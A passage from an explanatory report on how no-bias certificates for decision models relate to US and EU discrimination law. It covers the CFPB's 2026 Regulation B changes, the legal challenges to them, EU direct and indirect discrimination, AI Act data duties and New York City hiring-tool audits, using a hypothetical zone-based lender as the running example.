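Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account, traces the change to Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from guidance, regulation and enforcement. In lending, the doctrine had been part of Regulation B since 1977 as the "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, proposed removing it in November 2025 and adopted the change despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The final rule took effect on July 21, 2026. It also restricts special-purpose credit programs, which lenders use to reach disadvantaged groups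 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*).

The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. It now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

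A certificate is more relevant to federal credit enforcement than it was two years ago, because the zone lender's approval rates no longer concern the CFPB and a certificate addresses whether the model uses the protected attribute. But direct evidence of intent is more likely to come from emails and testimony than from a model's weights, and a certificate can't rule out such evidence.

The retreat may not last, and it doesn't cover everything. According to the Greenberg Traurig law firm's briefing *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the statute. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second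 such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so rejected job applicants and mortgage borrowers can still sue.

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court in September 2026 to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

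The zone lender could equalise its approval rates at 90% by accepting group A in zone 1 and group B in zone 2. Every pair would then be a bias instance, and the lender would be open to a claim of disparate treatment. Using income in zone 2 is a race-neutral alternative that keeps the certificate and narrows the gap from 80 points to 27. So a lender can sometimes reduce disparate impact without taking account of race, but it may not be able to close the gap completely that way.

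### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means putting a group at a particular disadvantage through an apparently neutral rule, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The zone lender would have to show that its rule meets this exception, and a no-bias certificate wouldn't help it do so.

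A bias instance is closer to direct discrimination in EU law than to disparate treatment in US law, because EU law doesn't generally require proof of intent. Accurate statistics are not necessarily a defence under EU law. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when their risks differed.

Even for direct discrimination, a certificate covers only part of the legal test, because the court sometimes treats the use of a proxy as direct discrimination too. In 2015 it held that an electricity company that had put meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town would have discriminated directly if it had done so for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin. A rule that depends only on the district has no bias instance. The court also treats refusing to hire a woman because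 she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, but a program could reject every pregnant applicant and still have a certificate for sex.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those used to recruit staff or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to do this. These duties cover the data, including its labels and proxies, which a no-bias certificate does not check. As passed in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, so the current text may give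 a different date.

### What regulators ask for

No regulator in the US or the EU appears to require a formal proof of individual fairness, or to have said that one would satisfy a legal duty. Where the law requires numbers, it tends to require group statistics. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city began enforcing in 2023, requires an independent audit that compares selection rates across sexes and ethnic groups. If the two lenders were hiring tools and A and B were ethnic groups, the audit would give group B a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, under the zone rule and 1 under the rule that uses z. The audit would therefore rank the rule that uses z above the zone rule, which is the reverse of a verifier's ranking.

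Albarghouthi and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a government agency could publish a statistical model of the population, and that organisations would have to measure the fairness of their decision programs against it. Their tool checks group fairness, so it could have detected the zone lender. For now, a company can offer a no-bias certificate as supporting evidence that its model doesn't use a protected attribute, alongside approval rates and an account of where its data came from.

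Bias instances are easier to use in a dispute. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. A bias instance consists of only two records and two decisions, which a court-appointed expert could reproduce in minutes. An applicant whom the zone lender rejected has no such pair and would need the approval rates of both groups to make a case.
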